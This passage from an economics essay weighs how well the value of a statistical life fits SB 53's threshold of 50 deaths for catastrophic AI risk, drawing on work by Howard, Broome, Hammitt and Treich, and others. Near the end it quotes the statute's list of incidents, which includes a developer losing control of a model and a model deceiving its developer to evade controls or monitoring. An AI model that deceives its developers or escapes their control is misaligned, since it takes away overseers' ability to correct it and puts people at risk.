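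Real behaviour may depart from the theory at much lower risks. Among the US combat soldiers in the previous section, the VSL rose elevenfold as the four-year risk went from 1 to 24 per 1,000. The dead-anyway effect would raise it by only about 2% over that range, so something else must explain most of the rise. The soldiers who tolerated danger best may have signed up first, or people's dislike of a risk may grow faster than the risk itself once it is easy to notice.

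### How small is small enough?

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, built this limit into his method for valuing medical risks. Heckerman (1991) describes the method in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, a book about a computer system for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Heckerman begins with a person who wants $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Multiplying both figures by 10,000 implies that the person would agree to be killed for $10 million, an inference Heckerman calls absurd.

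Howard gave each person a "small-risk value of life", to be used only for small risks, typically below 1 in 1,000. In that range, the amount someone would pay to avoid a risk or accept to take it is proportional to the risk. Above that range, the amount in his model is far from proportional, and at some level of risk no amount of money is enough for the person to accept it.

In the √w example, a large enough payment could make up for any risk short of certain death, because utility rises without limit as wealth grows. Suppose instead that unlimited money could make someone's life at most 25% better. If they take a risk p of dying, their expected utility is at most 1.25 × (1 − p) times its present level. When p is above 20%, this is less than their present utility, so no payment could persuade them to take the risk.

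Heckerman asked the pathologist advising his project how much the pathologist would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of two, with a median of $20 million per expected death. This matches the ratio of the damage threshold to the casualty threshold in AI law only by coincidence, but the answers show that a well-informed person could value his own life at $20 million. They also suggest that the 1-in-1,000 limit is cautious, though one person's answers are weak evidence.

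Howard's unit for such risks is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. At $14.2 million per expected death, a micromort costs $14.20. In *On fates comparable to death* (1984), Howard added a matching unit for severe disability so that people could weigh it consistently against death.

### Pandemics

A disaster can kill many people even if each person's risk of dying is small. Martin and Pindyck rely on this when they use the VSL to value preventing pandemics. They accept that people might pay much more than the VSL implies to avoid certain death, but think using it is legitimate here because any one person's probability of dying is small even in a severe pandemic.

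Their lower-risk case assumes a pandemic every 50 years on average, with an average death rate of about 4%, so each person's annual risk of death is roughly 2% × 4%, or 8 in 10,000. Their higher-risk case doubles the frequency, which raises the risk to 16 in 10,000. Howard's limit of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000, lies between the two.

They use the VSL for only one step. They set it at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, then calculate what fall in consumption would be as bad for a living person as death. Writing s for the multiple of seven and η for how quickly utility flattens as consumption rises, the fraction of consumption left after the equivalent fall is:

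ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))

With η = 2, ε is 1/8, so a death is as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption. With deaths and economic losses on the same scale, they estimate that people would permanently give up about 10% of their consumption to end the threat of pandemics in the lower-risk case, and 18% in the higher-risk case. For the United States in 2018, even their more conservative estimates were around $1 trillion a year.

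Martin and Pindyck point out an awkward implication of their method. Multiplying their VSL by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. No country could pay that, so adding up individual values overstates what a society would pay to prevent a very large number of deaths. They therefore tried multiples of two and three instead of seven. Even with these lower multiples, people would give up 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. The budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion in 2018, so the case for spending more doesn't depend on the exact VSL.

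Their defence of the VSL works best before a pandemic starts. Once one is under way, the risk to each person is closer to 4% than to 8 in 10,000. The average VSL that Hugonnier and colleagues found implies that a person would pay about $199,000 to avoid a 4% risk of death, which is four-fifths of what the average person would pay to avoid certain death.

In 2020, economists had to apply the VSL to a large risk of death. Barnett-Howell and Mobarak (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries*, used it to value the deaths that Covid-19 restrictions might prevent. Their model predicted that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill just under 0.8% of Americans, about 80 times the 1-in-10,000 risk in typical VSL studies. They doubted that the extrapolation was sound, and thought it probably understated the losses in countries with older populations. In the √w example,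 the VSL understates the losses if they are measured by what people would accept to bear the risk, and overstates them if they are measured by what people would pay to remove it. At a risk of 0.8% the error is about 1% either way, but it would be larger with a utility curve that bends more sharply.

### Does the value fall for very small risks?

Many people would face a far smaller risk than this from an AI disaster, so the small-risk end of the curve matters too. In the standard theory, the curve lies closer to its slope as the risk shrinks, and the person with $7.1 million should accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death for 1.4 cents.

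That conclusion seems wrong to many people. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted that most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. The theory implies that they should also accept some tiny chance of death to get five cents rather than two. Arrow called this idea "outrageous at first blush".

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, tested the intuition with larger sums. In 1998, members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an email asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would get a million francs, which they give as $220,000. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 refused. When the centre's members got the question again in 2009, 77 out of 120 refused. Taken literally, each refusal implies that the person valued their own life at more than $220 trillion.

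The respondents understood probability, as 84% of the first group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Of the 57 who answered both times, 12 switched from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had become parents or had more children in between. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that people who refused focused on the frightening outcome and ignored how unlikely it was.

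Ordinary risk aversion might explain some of the refusals. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that it can't explain why some people would refuse at any odds, because under expected utility there is always a risk small enough to accept. They prefer a rule that gives the worst outcome a fixed weight, however improbable it is. With a life valued at $3 million and a prize of $220,000, a weight above about 7% would make someone refuse however many pills there were.

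People are unlikely to live by such a rule. One respondent switched from no to yes after considering that they took much bigger risks every day for much smaller rewards. The question was also hypothetical, and swallowing a pill that may be poison feels different from driving to work. The survey shows that people may refuse to accept a tiny risk for money when someone describes it as a bet on their life, but it is poor evidence that $14.2 million is too low for tiny risks in general.

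Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, drew the opposite conclusion about tiny risks, that they call for a lower value per life. He was considering whether a particle collider on Long Island was worth running, given a very small chance that it would destroy the Earth. Johnson (2009), a law professor, explains his reasoning in *The Black Hole Case*. Posner started with a value of about $5 million per life, based on wage evidence. He noted that people might demand an infinite sum to face a 1-in-2 risk of death, and reasoned that for very small risks the sum they demand would fall faster than the risk. He therefore used $50,000 per life, a hundredth of the usual figure.

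Posner valued six billion lives at $300 trillion, then doubled that to allow for future generations. Discounting reduced the cost of extinction to $500 trillion. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, or about 1 in a million in all, so the expected loss was $500 million. The collider's expected benefits exceeded its other costs by only $400 million, so including the risk of extinction gave a net loss of $100 million.

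Johnson objects that the value of a life doesn't vary with the probability of losing it. A person who dies from eating a contaminated peach is equally dead whether the odds were one in a billion or one in three. He argues that if people demand disproportionately little money to accept tiny risks, that is irrational, and an analyst shouldn't build their mistake into the calculation. At $5 million per life, the present population alone is valued at $30 quadrillion, so a 1-in-a-million chance of losing it has an expected cost of $30 billion.

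Johnson's objection works against Posner's $50,000, but not as a general rule. The person in the √w example is entirely rational, yet the rate at which they trade money for risk changes a great deal between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 1 in 2, because their money runs out or because they are less likely to be alive to use it. Neither reason applies to a risk of 1 in a million, for which the payment is trivial. Posner's discount therefore needs evidence that people care disproportionately little about tiny risks, but he offered only a conjecture. Chanel and Chichilnisky note that smaller changes in risk tend to produce higher values per life in surveys, which suggests the opposite.

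### Fifty deaths among 39 million people, or among 100

The size of a disaster does not determine how much risk each person bears. If an incident has probability q and would kill 50 of the N people exposed to it, each of them has an average risk of:

q × 50/N

California has about 39 million people. Even if an incident were certain to kill 50 of them, each person's risk would be about 1.3 in a million, assuming equal exposure. At $14.2 million per expected death, each would pay about $18 to prevent it, and together they would pay $710 million. Treating the curve as a straight line causes negligible error at this level of risk. An incident would have to kill about 39,000 Californians, nearly 800 times the state's casualty threshold, before the average risk reached Howard's limit of 1 in 1,000.

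If an incident is certain to kill 50 people in a workplace of 100, each worker faces a 50% risk of death, and the VSL is no longer a reliable guide. If the workers are all like the person with $7.1 million, they would together pay $533 million to prevent the incident, or $10.7 million per expected death. To accept it, they would need $2.1 billion, or $42.6 million per expected death. The $20 million threshold ratio is about twice the first per-death figure and half the second, so it can look too high compared with what the workers would pay and too low compared with what they would accept.

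Few workplaces carry on under a certainty of disaster, though. A lower probability brings the risk to each worker back into the range where the VSL works:

| People exposed | Chance of an incident that kills 50 | Average risk to each person | Below 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | Certain | 1.3 in a million | Yes |
| 100,000 | Certain | 5 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 100 | Certain | 1 in 2 | No |
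| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | No |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 | Yes |

In the workplace of 100, each worker's risk of death stays below Howard's limit as long as the chance of the incident is under 1 in 500. The objection about large risks is therefore valid only when a disaster is fairly likely and most of the danger falls on a small group.

Some of the dangers in SB 53 would probably spread the risk widely. An engineered pathogen could reach almost anyone in the state, so each person's risk of dying in a 50-death outbreak would be tiny. A cyberattack on a chemical plant would mostly endanger the workers and people nearby, but if nobody can tell which of several hundred plants an attacker would choose, the risk at any one of them is still small beforehand. The statute's threshold of 50 is based on how many people are killed or seriously injured, regardless of how many were exposed, so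 it covers both cases in which the VSL is accurate and cases in which it could be wrong by a factor of three.

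## Are the victims of a future disaster statistical or identified lives?

Some critics object that the VSL can't apply to the 50 people killed in a disaster, who will have names and families, because it is estimated from the choices of people who each face a small risk and don't know whether they will be among the dead. This is a good objection to using the VSL after a disaster, but it is much weaker beforehand, when nobody can name the victims.

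### Schelling's distinction

In a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction between identified and statistical lives. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the best-known passage from Schelling's essay. In it, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and a great many strangers mail small donations. But when a report warns that without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone gives money.

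The girl is an identified life, a particular person known to be in danger. The hospital patients are statistical lives, because nobody can tell which of them the tax would save. Schelling limited his essay to statistical deaths. He thought the death of a named person involved "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", so economists couldn't treat preventing it as an ordinary consumer choice.

Most real dangers fall between the girl and the patients. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe a continuum that depends on how much people know about differences in risk. If a lift in one office block is faulty, its daily users are more identified than the population of the city, but less identified than someone already trapped in the lift.

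### Broome's sealed box

John Broome, then at Birkbeck College in London, thought economists were using the distinction between statistical and identified lives to hide a mistake. *Trying to value a life* (Broome, 1978) starts from the compensation test, a common justification for cost-benefit analysis. Under this test, a project's cost to someone it harms is the smallest sum they would accept as full compensation. If the people who gain can pay all these sums and still gain, the project can go ahead without making anyone worse off.

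Someone who is about to die and can't leave money to others has no use for a payment. No finite sum would compensate them, so the cost of any project that kills someone is infinite. Broome thought it obviously wrong to reject every such project, since one might spare millions of people great suffering. Economists had avoided this result by following Ezra Mishan and pricing the risk of death rather than death itself. People will accept a finite sum for a small risk, and the analyst adds up the sums.

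Suppose a project will kill exactly one of 1,000 people, all of them like the person with $7.1 million in the previous section. Each would accept about $14,200 to bear a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, or $14.2 million in total, so the project passes the test if it is worth $20 million. Now suppose a computer has already worked out who will die, and the name is in a sealed box. If someone opens the box, the other 999 people need no compensation, but no sum is enough for the person named. The project then fails the test however much it is worth, although it would kill the same person whether or not anyone opened the box.

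In another of Broome's cases, the government knows who will die but hasn't told them, so it can still compensate them cheaply. He also compared a project that will kill one known person with one that will kill a thousand unknown people. Pricing the risk favours the second project.

Broome concluded that governments using the value of a statistical life take unfair advantage of ignorance. Officials know that someone will die and that no payment would satisfy that person, but they don't know who it will be. In his view, the correct valuation is ex post, made once a project's effects are known. He thought an ex ante valuation, made while each person faces only a risk, is useful only if it comes close to the ex post one, which it never does for deaths.

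He did not claim that life is infinitely valuable. No number of roses could compensate someone for a major loss, but that shows only that roses are a poor measure of major losses. Money can measure larger losses than roses can, but not death. A compensation test can therefore show that a project is good but not that it is bad, and it can't help judge any project that kills someone.

### The case for judging in advance

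Broome quotes an earlier defence by Mishan. Economists generally accept that each person is the best judge of their own interest, so an analyst should use the sum a person chooses while aware of how little they know. Someone who accepts $14,200 for a 1-in-1,000 risk understands that they may die and never spend it. If they do die, they have lost the gamble, but that doesn't show that anyone tricked them into it. People make similar choices when they take up deep-sea fishing or drive to a wedding.

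Broome's cases are most persuasive when someone could easily remove the ignorance. Officials who have the names and keep quiet are deceiving the people whose consent they want. But we could deal with that problem and keep ex ante valuation by requiring officials to make reasonable checks and disclose what they know.

Broome replied in advance that it hardly matters whether anyone can find out who will die, because particular people will die in any case. This assumes that the deaths are certain. If a disaster may never happen, there may be no particular person who will die in it. Applied to such a disaster, his reasoning gives even a one-in-a-billion chance of a death an infinite expected cost, so nearly every road and power station would fail the test. Broome could accept this, since he already thought the test useless for deadly projects. But an official choosing between two safety measures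 would then have no way to compare their costs.

Broome's paper soon drew published criticism, including a reply by Jones-Lee (1979), *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*. Hammitt and Treich later worked out in detail why revealing who will die changes the answer.

### What information does to the sums

In their example, two people each have wealth w, survive the year with probability p and get no benefit from money after death. Each person's expected utility is pw. To accept an extra risk x, a person needs a payment C that leaves their expected utility unchanged:

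(p − x)(w + C) = pw, so C = xw/(p − x)

Suppose two people each have $1 million, and a project exposes them to an average 10% risk of death that they would not otherwise face. If that is all they know, each needs about $111,000 in compensation. If they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other faces none, the first needs $250,000 and the second needs nothing, an average of $125,000. A project worth $120,000 to each of them would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only if they don't know who bears the risk.

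The project raises average expected utility by the same amount in both cases. The compensation differs because, as in the dead-anyway effect, a dollar is worth less to the person at greater risk. When neither person knows their own risk, a dollar is worth the same to both, and adding up the dollars gives the right answer. Hammitt and Treich's analysis therefore supports the uninformed valuation, which Broome called worthless.

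Broome's later view is closer to theirs than this suggests. In *How to value a person's life*, a restatement of his argument, he compares money used in this way to a measuring rod that keeps changing length. He argues that the value of a risk is proportional to its probability, but the compensation people demand for it is not. Analysts also assume that value is proportional to probability when they multiply $14.2 million by the expected number of deaths.

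Hammitt and Treich define social welfare as the average of everyone's expected utility. On that definition, it makes no difference whether two people each face a 10% risk or one faces 20% and the other faces none. Anyone who thinks it unfair to put all the danger on one person will want a different definition. Alistair Ulph argued in 1982 that the utilitarian framework was the source of Broome's paradox.

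Information has the opposite effect on willingness to pay. Suppose the same two people each have an 80% chance of surviving, and a safety measure will raise it by 10 percentage points on average. Without knowing more, each would pay about $111,000. If they learn that one of them will gain 20 points and the other nothing, the one who gains would pay $200,000 and the other nothing. Identifying who benefits therefore lowers the measure's apparent value to an average of $100,000 per person.

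Hammitt and Treich show that better information about whose risk a project changes never lowers the total compensation people would accept for added risk, and never raises the total they would pay to reduce risk. Information about who was already in danger has no consistent effect on either total. Cost-benefit analysis therefore doesn't inherently favor identified lives.

The same calculation applies to the 50 deaths in the casualty threshold. Suppose an incident is certain to kill 50 people, everyone resembles the person with $7.1 million, and people gradually learn more about where the deaths will occur. People outside the endangered group would pay nothing and need no compensation.

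| What people know about the 50 victims | Risk to each person in the group | Total they would pay to prevent the incident | Total they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are among 39 million Californians | 1.3 in a million | $710 million | $710 million |
| They are among 100,000 people living near a plant | 5 in 10,000 | $710 million | $711 million |
| They are among the plant's 1,000 workers | 1 in 20 | $692 million | $767 million |
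| They are among 100 workers on one shift | 1 in 2 | $533 million | $2.13 billion |
| Their names | Certain death | $355 million | No sum is enough |

The totals barely change until the group shrinks to about 1,000 people, so knowing roughly who is in danger does little to undermine the VSL.

### Do people care more about a victim they can identify?

Those totals are what people would pay for their own safety or accept to give some of it up. Schelling's example of the girl is about what strangers give, and they seem to give more once they know whom they are helping. In 1987, Americans sent over $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours. If people care more about identified victims, the VSL might understate what society wants to spend on them.

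Jenni and Loewenstein pointed out that an identified victim differs from a statistical one in several ways at once. People know more about the identified victim, the death is more certain, the victim makes up a larger share of those at risk, and the decision comes after the accident. The researchers wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one of these respects and gave them to 127 students and shoppers. Of these, 86 rated each scenario separately and 41 compared the two scenarios in each pair.

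The share of people at risk who could be saved mattered most. Of the 86 who gave ratings, 44 thought it more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange than to save 25 of the 50,000 who die on US roads. Thirteen thought the reverse, and 29 rated the two equally. Describing an accident victim as a young secretary on her way to see her parents made no significant difference.

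In the closest test of the ex ante and ex post distinction, people rated both rescuing someone already poisoned by a pesticide and preventing an imminent exposure to it. Twelve rated the rescue higher, and 24 rated prevention higher. If people cared more about victims after the event, more of them should have favored the rescue.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, then tried to isolate the effect of identification by giving people no information about the victim. In a laboratory game with 76 students, everyone received $10 and half of them lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. Some drew the other person's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

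Small and Loewenstein found a smaller difference outside the laboratory. They paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey and then asked them to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. Each person received a letter describing four families, one of whom would get a new house. In some letters the charity had already chosen the family, and in others it would choose later. Nobody learned which family it was. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

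*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in a much larger test, with 1,765 people in its first experiment. In the version closest to Small and Loewenstein's, participants could keep 60 pence and give a child in need 10 pence, or keep 50 pence and give the child 50 pence. When the researchers had already selected the child, 93% of participants chose the generous option, compared with 92% when they had not. Because so many people chose it anyway, there was little room for an increase. However, a second experiment gave some participants the child's name, age, nationality and photograph, and those children received no more help either.

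*Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, reports another failed replication. In 2024, Maier and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic and found an effect size of 0.000. For donations of a few dollars to strangers, at least, the identified-victim effect now looks small at best.

Governments may have other reasons to spend heavily on rescues. Hammitt and Treich mention legal responsibility. A mining company director who refuses to pay to save a trapped miner may be liable, even after spending large sums on preventing accidents. Politicians may also respond to a visible group or to the public's emotions. Concern for other people's welfare doesn't by itself justify a premium for identified victims, because someone with that concern also cares about what a safety measure costs those people.

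### Before and after an incident

SB 53's casualty count first applies when a developer assesses a catastrophic risk, before anyone knows whether an incident will happen or who would die in it. The potential victims are statistical lives, so the VSL is the right kind of figure for the risks they face. Broome's point about removable ignorance still partly applies. If a developer's tests show that most of the danger falls on technicians in a few laboratories, those technicians should know about it, and a VSL based on the wider public may not reflect what they would pay to avoid the danger or accept to face it.

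The count can also apply to harm that has already happened, through the term "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
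- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the clause on materialised risks applies the 50-person count to past harm, and its wording leaves some doubt about how the count works. If a pathogen that could have killed thousands kills 20 people, a catastrophic risk has arguably materialised, even though the number of victims is below the threshold.

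When investigators are counting the dead, the VSL no longer describes a choice that any of the victims can make. The $724 million it gives for 51 deaths is roughly what a large population would have paid beforehand to remove the risk. It doesn't measure what the victims or their families have lost, so the objection succeeds here. Property is easier to value after the event, because repair bills and market prices still measure the damage. (SB 53 excludes falls in the value of equity in a separate section, so it agrees with the FRONTIER Act on that point.)

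The objection has little practical effect on the statute, though, because the developer only has to report the incident, not put a dollar value on the victims' lives. If a large developer fails to report it, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The statute provides no payment to victims' families.

A report may also lead officials to consider measures against the next incident. Nobody knows whom those measures would save, so the VSL is again the right kind of figure, even while the public mourns the named victims of the last one.

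### What payments after a death are for

Families can sue under other laws, and courts then put dollar figures on deaths, but these figures measure different losses from the VSL. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2005) compares how American regulators and courts treat deaths. Regulators use a fixed VSL, which represents what a person loses by dying. Courts in most states leave that loss out of damages. They concentrate on lost income and usually let dependants recover the financial support they have lost, both of which regulators leave out.

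Suppose a 40-year-old who earns $60,000 a year dies, and would have spent 70% of that income on their family for another 25 years. The family loses $1.05 million in support before discounting. The death of a retired person with no dependants might cause no loss of support. A regulator would use $14.2 million for a statistical death in either group. The court's figure is meant to replace money that the survivors would have received, so it can be far lower than the regulator's without implying that the retired person's life was worthless.

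The fund that Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly offered families a faster alternative to going to court. According to NCJRS (2004), a US government library on criminal justice, the fund paid the survivors of 2,880 people killed, and 97% of bereaved families took part. The Department of Justice (2005) put the average award for a death at $2,082,128 and the median at $1,677,633. In 2025 prices the average is roughly $3.5 million, a quarter of the Department of Transportation's VSL.

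Awards ranged from $250,000 to more than $7 million. They depended on each victim's earnings, assets and insurance policies, according to JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004). The published averages are the amounts left after the fund deducted money that families received from other sources. Such deductions make sense if the aim is to meet a family's financial needs, but not if it is to measure how bad a death was, because a death is no less bad if the victim had life insurance. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later thought it might have been better to pay every eligible claimant the same amount.

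Using compensation figures to decide how much to spend on safety can be disastrous. The Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by the economist Kip Viscusi, recounts how Ford valued each burn death at about $200,000, based on wrongful-death damages, when it analysed the risk of fire in its Pinto car. Ford found that a safer fuel tank would cost three times the value of the lives it saved. By that calculation, any value above $600,000 per death would have justified the change.

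Viscusi and Hersch, in *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages*, warn against the reverse mistake, routinely using the VSL to set compensation. They would use it to set the total a company pays in wrongful-death cases that warrant punitive damages, which courts impose to punish and deter. If the company expects to pay $14.2 million for each death it causes, it has reason to spend up to that amount to prevent one. Compensation would still cover the family's losses, and punitive damages would make up the rest of the total. Cooter (2003) goes further in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, arguing that when money can't make up for a loss, such as the death of a child, courts should base damages on how reasonable people respond to the risk of such a loss.

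If an AI incident killed 50 people and punitive damages were justified, Viscusi and Hersch's approach would give total damages of $710 million. At the September 11 fund's average, about $175 million of that would be compensation and the other $535 million would be for deterrence.

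## Do fifty deaths in one disaster count for more than fifty separate deaths?

The VSL gives $710 million for 50 deaths whether the people die together or in 50 unrelated accidents. Anyone who thinks that dying together makes the loss worse will find the VSL too low for judging a disaster. If each death in a 50-death disaster counted for 41% more than an ordinary one, the VSL would match the threshold ratio of $20 million per death.

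### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

Suppose a stretch of road kills exactly one person every year, while a chemical plant has a 1-in-50 chance each year of an accident that kills 50. Each hazard causes one expected death a year (1/50 × 50), so an analyst using the VSL would spend up to $14.2 million a year to remove either. Someone who is catastrophe averse prefers many small accidents to one large accident with the same expected number of deaths, and would pay more to make the plant safe. Someone with the opposite preference, which *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls catastrophe acceptance, would pay more to make the road safe.

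A common way to express these attitudes is to give an accident with d deaths a harm of:

d^γ

If γ is 1, harm rises in proportion to deaths, as it does when an analyst multiplies deaths by the VSL. A γ above 1 means catastrophe aversion, and a γ below 1 means catastrophe acceptance. Each death in a 50-death accident counts for 50^(γ − 1) times as much as a death in an accident that kills one person. With γ = 1.2, each of the 50 deaths counts for about 2.2 single deaths, and the whole accident is about 109 times as bad as one that kills a single person.

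Intuition doesn't settle what γ should be. The US President and Vice President avoid flying together, so that one crash can't kill both. But Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. If they split up, exactly one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1-in-4 chance that all four die and a 3-in-4 chance that nobody does. There is one expected death either way, and Schelling thought the family should take the same plane.

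### The case for extra weight

Rheinberger and Treich quote an example in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems. The first has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each causes 200 expected deaths, valued at $2.84 billion using the VSL. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

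He is probably right about that case, because a country that lost two-thirds of its people might also lose its hospitals, food supply and government. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Martin and Pindyck call such events "non-marginal" and warn that considering each one in isolation can lead to policies far from optimal. But the loss of 50 people in a state of 39 million does not threaten its hospitals, food supply or government, so Sunstein's example is a poor guide to a threshold of 50.

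The physicist Adrian Kent argued for extra weight while examining the Long Island collider that Posner later considered. One group of physicists had used astronomical evidence to put the chance that it would destroy the Earth within ten years at below 2 in 100 million, which they called a safe bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by six billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, he argued, so the bound wasn't reassuring by itself. (It was only an upper limit, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero.)

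That much follows from counting expected deaths, without assuming catastrophe aversion. Kent also assumed that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. He based this on the principle that rational people are averse to risk, which also explains why they buy insurance.

The analogy with insurance is weak. A household's second $100,000 loss hurts more than its first because the household is poorer by then, but someone who dies in a disaster doesn't lose more because 49 other people die too. Kent's stronger reason applies to extinction but not to 50 deaths, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. He put their number very roughly at 10^17, about ten million times the world's population.

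A better reason to worry about a 50-death disaster is its effect on everyone else. Zeckhauser's *The Economics of Catastrophes* (1996) contrasts the 130 people who died when a USAir plane crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 with the roughly 1,000 who died on American roads that week. The public saw only the plane crash as a catastrophe. Zeckhauser calls this the "catastrophe mentality" and thinks people give too much weight to deaths that happen together. But he also treats the anxiety and changes in behaviour that follow a disaster as real harms. The radiation leak at Three Mile Island was expected to cause less than one case of cancer, but it helped hold back the US nuclear industry for decades, even though coal power was far more dangerous to health.

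These wider costs can be much larger than the direct ones, and an AI disaster might similarly discredit systems that had nothing to do with it. But the wider costs aren't proportional to the number of deaths. Three Mile Island had an enormous effect despite causing almost no direct harm to health, while Americans hardly noticed typhoons that killed 4,300 people in China in 1994. So it makes more sense to estimate the cost of the disruption separately and add it to the total than to raise the value of every death.

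### Why avoiding catastrophe can be unfair

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding catastrophe conflicts with sharing risk fairly. Suppose two workers have a dangerous job. If one does all of it, that worker has a 20% risk of death and the other has none, so they can't both die. If they share it, each has an independent 10% risk, and there is a 1% chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. Sharing the danger seems fairer, but someone averse to catastrophe would want one worker to bear it all. Keeney assumed that the risks were independent, but Rheinberger and Treich report that the result extends to some linked risks.

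Catastrophe aversion can also lead an official to choose an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose 50 people can take a ferry that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sinking and killing them all, or drive separately, each with a 1.1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Each person is safer on the ferry, which causes 0.05 expected deaths, compared with 0.055 on the road. An official who counted each death in a 50-death disaster twice would score the ferry at 0.1 and send everyone by road.

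Rheinberger and Treich identify this as a general problem with rules that judge outcomes after the event. Such rules can violate the Pareto principle, under which an option is better if everyone affected prefers it. An analyst who considers only each person's own risk, as in a VSL calculation, avoids the problem because that risk is the same whether or not others die at the same time.

### What people choose in surveys

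If the public strongly disliked large accidents, a government might reasonably give them extra weight anyway. To look for evidence of this dislike, Rheinberger and Treich tabulated 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen showed acceptance of catastrophe, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

In one of these studies, from 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to concentrate on large accidents. This is some of the most relevant evidence available because the single accident in the question is close in size to the threshold in the AI laws.

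Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had found something similar in 1984. They asked several hundred students whether to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Some of the other evidence for acceptance is weaker than it appears from the tally. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders at risk from a disease, with a limited supply of serum. If every islander got the same dose, each would have a 10% chance of dying. If the 50 northerners got all the serum, each northerner would have a 5% chance of dying and each of the 50 southerners 15%. Ten people would die on average in either case, and all but one participant chose equal doses.

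Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal doses spread the possible death toll more widely. But the spread barely differs, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. Participants were almost certainly responding to the unfairness of giving the southerners nothing, and their answers to a separate question about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

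Philippe Hubert and colleagues ran one of the three studies that found aversion. In 1991 they asked 22 senior French public administrators what probability of an accident killing 100 people, or 1,000, would be as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of an accident killing 10. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The administrators gave lower probabilities, which showed strong catastrophe aversion.

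The sample was small, and these officials were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking of their duties or of who would get the blame. Officials and the public also differed in a 2012 Swedish traffic study. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while about 40% of administrators preferred to prevent small accidents, about 40% preferred to prevent large ones, and the rest had no preference. So officials who give large accidents extra weight on the public's behalf may be misjudging what the public wants.

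All these choices were hypothetical. Few people have had to decide which strangers to protect, and the researchers usually told participants to ignore the cost. Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems but can't involve deaths. In one such experiment, people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them independently than against one that struck others at the same time, which also suggests that people would rather suffer losses together.

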